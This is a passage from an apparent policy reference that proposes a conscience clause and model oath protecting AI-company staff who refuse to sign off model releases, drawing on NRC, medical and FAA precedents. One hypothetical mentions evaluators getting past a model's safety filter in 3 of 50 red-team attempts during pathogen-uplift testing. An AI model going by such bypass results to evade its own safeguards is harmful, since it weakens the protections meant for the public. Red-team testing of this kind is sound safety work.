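Fear may be one reason for the low number, however. In a 2013 survey of NRC staff who had made formal objections, 75% said they received poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views. These are the impressions of a small, self-selected group, but an audit confirmed that several objectors had received lower ratings in the next appraisal period, according to a staff study disclosed in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The auditors could not show that the objections were the cause. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about 15% said they would not use the procedures, and 82% of those feared negative consequences.

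*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the NRC's procedures with those of other organisations. At the Food and Drug Administration, a manager who decides against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. This takes very little effort, and an AI company could easily copy it.

### Conscience clauses in medicine

Medical conscience clauses are more generous in that the objector doesn't have to show that anything is dangerous. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has to take part in an abortion to which they conscientiously object. In court, the objector has to prove that the objection is genuine. The right to refuse doesn't cover treatment needed to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

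In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who had objected to supervising colleagues involved in abortions. It held that the right to refuse to "participate" covered only hands-on involvement. By that standard, an engineer could refuse to open access to a model, but his manager could not refuse to schedule staff for launch day. A clause meant to protect supervisors too has to mention them explicitly.

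In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s prohibit institutions that receive certain federal funds from punishing staff who refuse on moral or religious grounds to assist with abortions. One provision also covers research. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse, Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, could not sue her hospital under the amendments, because Congress had not given individuals that right. A protection clause should therefore state that employees can enforce it themselves.

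Conscience clauses are workable partly because they cover only a few named procedures, so a hospital can plan shifts around the objectors. An AI company could do the same for military projects, which is roughly what DeepMind's staff are asking for. Releases are a much larger part of its business, so it is more likely to accept a test of reasonable belief for them, which would let managers check an objector's grounds.

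### Who may refuse, and on what grounds

The clause should cover everyone whose work contributes directly to a release. SB 53 covers only risk staff, which leaves out the engineer who opens access to the model. Contractors need the same protection, or the company could give them the tasks that its employees refuse.

There are four possible grounds for refusal:

1. *The release would break the law.* The employee should need only a reasonable belief, because California's section 1102.5 protects a refusal only if she is right.
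2. *The release would break the safety framework.* The clause should refer to the version in force when the company assigned the task, so that nobody can edit out a missing test over the weekend.
3. *The task would mislead someone.* This was Sulston's own concern, and it is usually easy to check.
4. *The release would put people in serious danger.* The engineer needs this ground, and companies will resist it most.

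A drafter can narrow the danger ground without requiring the harm to be imminent. The ground could cover only death or serious injury and require the employee to identify a test result, a missing safeguard or a way the harm could happen. Vague grounds also hurt employees. Pollock mentions a Colorado nurse who was dismissed for refusing to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for the patients. She lost her case, partly because the statute she cited contained only general principles. LawAI notes that it is often hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether judge-made protection will apply. An employee with three days to decide needs grounds she can check against the documents she has.

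The protected acts should include refusing a task, withholding a signature and recording dissent in the release file. Signatures should be listed separately because managers have a strong reason to press for them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, authorises some Boeing employees to certify aircraft on its behalf. FAA (2025) found that another employee had pressed one of them to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the certifying employee had determined that it did not comply with the standards. The agency proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations. American Machinist reports two earlier cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure from managers but found that the signatories had still done their duty. AI evaluators do not have the backing of a regulator, as those signatories did.

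### Notice, review and reassignment

The employee should give written notice stating the task, her ground for refusing it and the facts. A few lines are enough. She should also offer to do other work. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, similarly advises its members in *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* to explain the hazard, offer to do other, safe work, and not walk off the job.

Her manager could judge the refusal fastest, but he wants the release. An internal panel would know more about the model than an outsider, but its members also depend on the company for their pay. The best choice is probably an outside reviewer from a list that the company and its staff have agreed on in advance, with confidentiality terms already signed. The reviewer should decide only whether the employee has reasonable grounds, not whether the model is safe. That makes a 48-hour limit realistic, even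 though the NRC's trials took more than a week. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the refusal should count as justified, because otherwise a company could win by delaying.

The company should be free to give the task to somebody else, because the clause protects the employee but doesn't let them veto the release. A short pause is reasonable when the employee says that the release would break the law or the framework, or mislead someone, since a reviewer can usually check this quickly. For other claims of danger, it is enough for the executive who approves the release to read the notice and answer it in writing, because pausing for every such claim would let any employee hold up any launch.

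### Proof and remedies

If the company punishes an employee within twelve months of a refusal, it should have to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Twelve months is sensible because it normally includes the next appraisal, where the NRC's objectors reported the most harm. The clause should also state that a justified refusal is not insubordination. Pollock cites a railway employee who said he had lost his job for refusing to alter pollution reports. He lost in court because he did not contest his employer's evidence that it had demoted him for insubordination.

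The railway statute offers a good list of remedies: the old job back with the same seniority, lost pay with interest, compensation, legal costs, and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. Employees cannot waive these rights through "any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". A clause for AI staff should also name equity, since it may be worth several times their salary.

### A model text

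The following text is this reference's own illustration. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law and to the company's share plan.

#### Part one: the employee's oath

> I will be truthful about the AI systems I build, test or describe, and I will not sign a statement about them that I believe is false or misleading. I will not help to release a system when I have reasonable grounds to believe that the release would break the law or my employer's published safety framework, or would put people in real danger of death or serious injury. If I refuse a task, I will promptly give my reasons in writing and carry on with my other work.

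#### Part two: the employer's undertaking

> 1. This undertaking is part of the contract of everyone who works on a release, including supervisors and contractors. The company will not change it without that person's written consent, or penalise anyone for withholding consent.
> 2. A person may refuse a task, withhold a signature or record dissent if he or she reasonably believes that the task or the release would:
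>    (a) break the law;
>    (b) break the safety framework in force when the company assigned the task;
>    (c) mislead the public, a customer or an official body; or
>    (d) create a real danger of death or serious injury that the planned safeguards do not adequately reduce.
> 3. The person will give written notice of the task, the ground and the facts, and will do other suitable work on full pay. Under 2(d), the facts must include a test result, a missing safeguard or a way in which the harm could happen.
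> 4. An independent reviewer, from a list agreed with staff, will decide within 48 hours whether the person has reasonable grounds. If the reviewer decides for the person, or does not decide in time, the company must accept the refusal. If the reviewer decides against the person, the company may require the task, but will not penalise the person for having waited.
> 5. The company may give the task to another person who has read the notice. Under 2(a), (b) or (c), it will not release the system until the reviewer decides or the 48 hours end. It has to pause only once for each issue. Whoever approves the release will first answer the notice in writing.
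> 6. The company will not dismiss or demote a person for a justified refusal, exclude the person from other work, or reduce his or her pay, appraisal, equity or access to share sales. A justified refusal is not misconduct or poor performance.
> 7. If the company takes any of the actions in paragraph 6 within 12 months of a notice, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the refusal.
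> 8. The person may enforce this undertaking in court or by arbitration. During the dispute the company will advance up to 12 months' pay, repayable if the person loses. A person who wins will receive all lost pay and equity, legal costs, and either the job back or a further year's pay. The company will never make equity already earned depend on giving up these rights.
> 9. This undertaking does not cover urgent work that reduces a danger, such as a security patch or a shutdown, or a refusal on grounds that the person knows to be false.

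The oath uses "I will not" rather than "I may refuse" because courts have given more weight to professional duties than to permissions. The exclusion for security work has a precedent in the railway statute, which does not give security staff the right to refuse hazardous work.

### An unfinished test

Suppose a large AI developer in California plans to release a model on Monday. Its safety framework requires it to finish a test of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, but the test will run until Wednesday, two days after the release. On the Thursday before the release, a manager tells an evaluator to sign a statement that all testing is complete, and she refuses.

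If she has only taken an oath, the company can dismiss her, ask a colleague to sign, and go ahead with the release on Monday. She might have a claim in a state that follows New Jersey, but the oath itself gives her none.

Current California law helps her much more. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so section 1102.5 should protect her refusal, and the statement would also be false. But the company could argue that its framework allows preliminary results, and if a judge agreed, she would lose that part of her case. Nobody has to settle the point before Monday, and she could be out of work for a long time before a court does.

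Under the model clause, she sends a notice at 3 p.m. on Thursday. In it, she states that the pathogen test ends on Wednesday, that the framework requires the result before release, and that she will sign once the test is finished. She offers to work on another report in the meantime. The reviewer needs to read only the framework and the test log, and has until 3 p.m. on Saturday. If the reviewer agrees with her, the company can't penalise her for refusing.

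The company can still look for another signatory, who would have to read her notice first. The executive who approves the release would then have to explain in writing why the company is going ahead without the result. That document would be awkward to show to California's attorney general, so most companies would probably wait until Wednesday for the result.

### The same release with every test complete

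Now suppose the test finished on time. Of 100 novices who used the model, 12 completed the exercise, compared with 4 of 100 who did not use it. The framework allows up to 15. Her team also got past the model's safety filter in 3 of 50 attempts. The manager asks her to sign a statement that testing is complete and a recommendation to release. She thinks the model is too dangerous.

She has no reason to withhold the statement, because it is true, but she objects to the recommendation. Companies should keep these two signatures separate so that an evaluator can certify the facts without endorsing the decision.

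A bare oath leaves her in much the same position as Pierce, with a sincere view and colleagues who disagree. Section 1102.5 does not protect her refusal because the release is lawful. SB 53 may protect her written warning if she reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic, but it does not protect her refusal.

Under the model clause, she can cite danger as her ground for refusing. She has two specific results to support it, and the reviewer need only accept that a reasonable evaluator could think the model too dangerous, even if the reviewer disagrees. The framework's limit of 15 is evidence against her but does not decide the matter. She would probably succeed. The company could still assign the recommendation to someone else and release the model on Monday, once an executive had answered her notice.

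### What refusing would cost her

The evaluator's expected loss shows how much each version helps her. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, has $900,000 of unvested equity, and would need six months to find a similar job. Dismissal would cost her $150,000 in salary and all the unvested equity, $1,050,000 in total. For simplicity, assume that she recovers either the whole amount or nothing, and leave out legal costs. Her expected loss is then:

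chance of dismissal × (1 − chance of recovery) × $1,050,000

The percentages in the table are invented too. The bare-oath rows assume that no statute helps her.

| Facts | Protection | Chance of dismissal | Chance of recovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test unfinished | Bare oath | 40% | 10% | $378,000 |
| Test unfinished | California law | 30% | 50% | $157,500 |
| Test unfinished | Model clause | 10% | 80% | $21,000 |
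| Tests complete | Bare oath | 40% | 0% | $420,000 |
| Tests complete | California law | 35% | 20% | $294,000 |
| Tests complete | Model clause | 15% | 60% | $63,000 |

If she has only an oath, keeping it costs her more than a year's salary on average. California law cuts that cost by more than half when the test is unfinished, but by only 30% when every test is complete. The clause therefore adds the most protection, in dollars, when every test is complete.

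The result holds even if the clause doesn't make dismissal less likely. If the chance of dismissal in the unfinished-test case stayed at 30%, as under California law, an 80% chance of recovery would still reduce her expected loss to $63,000. Excluding equity from the clause would raise her expected loss more, from $21,000 to $93,000, because she could recover only her salary.

### Attempts to misuse the clause

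An employee who expects a bad appraisal on Friday might send a notice on Thursday to gain 12 months of protection. Dated records of her poor work should satisfy the company's burden of proof if they are good enough, but the company would have more trouble if her manager had never written anything down. This is a drawback of the clause, although the clause also gives managers a reason to keep honest records.

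The reviewer should not try to guess her motives, because someone with a grudge can still be right that a test is unfinished. The NRC tells its panels to ignore an objector's qualifications and possible motives. Her honesty matters later, if the company claims she knew her grounds were false. The NRC also declines to reconsider an issue without significant new information. The model clause similarly allows only one pause per issue. Otherwise, ten colleagues could send the same notice in turn and delay a release for 20 days.

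A whole team might also refuse. If all six evaluators decline to sign because a test is unfinished, the company should finish the test. If every test is complete and all six think the model too dangerous, their refusals could stop the release, even though the clause gives none of them a veto. It would be better to let a senior executive sign in his or her own name after reading the notices than to limit how many people may refuse, because a limit would protect only those who objected first. The company would still decide, but the executive could not later claim that the experts had approved.

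The hardest case is a company that respects the clause, reassigns the task and releases the model anyway. The evaluator keeps her job, but the public is no safer unless the written answer makes an executive reconsider. To stop such releases, a drafter needs a different promise, such as one that the company will not release any model until an independent body has confirmed the test results. That promise belongs in the safety framework because SB 53 would require a large developer to honor it there.

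Reassignment can also be a punishment, and Pierce felt demoted after Ortho moved her off loperamide. The model clause lets the company take away only the disputed task. It also requires the replacement to be a person. Without that requirement, the company could have an AI agent open access to the model, and nobody else would have to read the notice first.
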